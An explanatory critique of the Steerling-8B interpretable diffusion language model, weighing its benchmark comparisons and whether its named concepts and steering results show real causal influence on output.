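Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling as within about 10% of these models on average and ahead of those with comparable budgets. The 10% is relative, and Steerling's average is 6.2 percentage points below the others' average of 57.8. Its average is also 10 points below that of LLaDA, which had about the same compute as the two models Steerling beats. LLaDA is the most relevant comparison because it is also a diffusion model.

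Steerling's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek depends on a single test, the GSM8K maths problems. Steerling scores 44.4% on it, against 13.1% for Llama 2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek, but scored 14% before a mid-training stage that deliberately added maths data. Without GSM8K, its average is 52.9%, below Llama 2's 54.0% and DeepSeek's 54.6%.

The comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025, so they are weak baselines for a model released in 2026. Guide Labs ran Steerling's tests itself and took the other scores from published reports, whose test settings may differ. After instruction training, Steerling averages 33.6% on a set of six tests, below DeepSeek's 37.4% and far below LLaDA's 54.7%. The models also differ in training data, design and compute, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concept module, and they neither support nor refute the claim that interpretability reduces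 accuracy only slightly.

### Whether the named concepts affect the output

Soon after the release, a forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model's units to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The model might learn to produce the labels alongside its real computation.

The concepts affect the output only when the residual is held fixed. Changing an activation then changes the token scores by exactly the predicted amount. If the residual is recalculated, it cancels the change and the scores stay the same. The module also comes after all the transformer layers, so its labels describe parts of the final vector but don't explain how the transformer produced it. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable.

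One of their experiments supports part of the objection. They trained one model with true labels replacing the predicted concepts half the time, and another with no replacement. Without replacement, the match between concept vectors and their names dropped from about 3.7 to 2.6, but the loss and test accuracy hardly changed. The concept vectors evidently didn't have to match their names for the model to predict text well, so good performance is weak evidence that the named concepts matter.

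Steering is a more direct test. For each of 72 concepts, Madsen and colleagues added the concept's vector inside the transformer. A language model then gave the resulting text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
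| Before mid-training, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before mid-training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly changes what the model writes about. Before mid-training, it had a lower combined score than naming the concept in the prompt, because prompting gave much better text. About a third of the concepts also failed to activate at any steering strength. Mid-training raised steering's combined score to the level prompting had reached on the earlier, weaker model. The main results don't include prompting after mid-training, so it is unclear whether steering now matches it.

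In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, which the company published in February 2026, Nguyen (2026) steered Steerling towards 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the text kept 84% of its original quality. The test did not compare steering with prompting, which Nguyen calls "often unreliable". Madsen and colleagues' comparison does not support that claim.

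The steering results after mid-training are also weaker evidence about ordinary predictions, because Guide Labs trained the model to respond to steering. In four short phases, the researchers injected concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the matching unit and for choosing words typical of the concept. In a separate comparison, these phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 with little change in test accuracy. This shows that a model can learn to respond to its concept vectors, but not that those vectors largely determined its text beforehand.

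No independent group appears to have published tests of Steerling. The evidence on its concepts also relies heavily on one outside model, a version of Mistral that tagged the sample passages, named the concepts, and judged whether the concept vectors matched those names and whether steering had worked.
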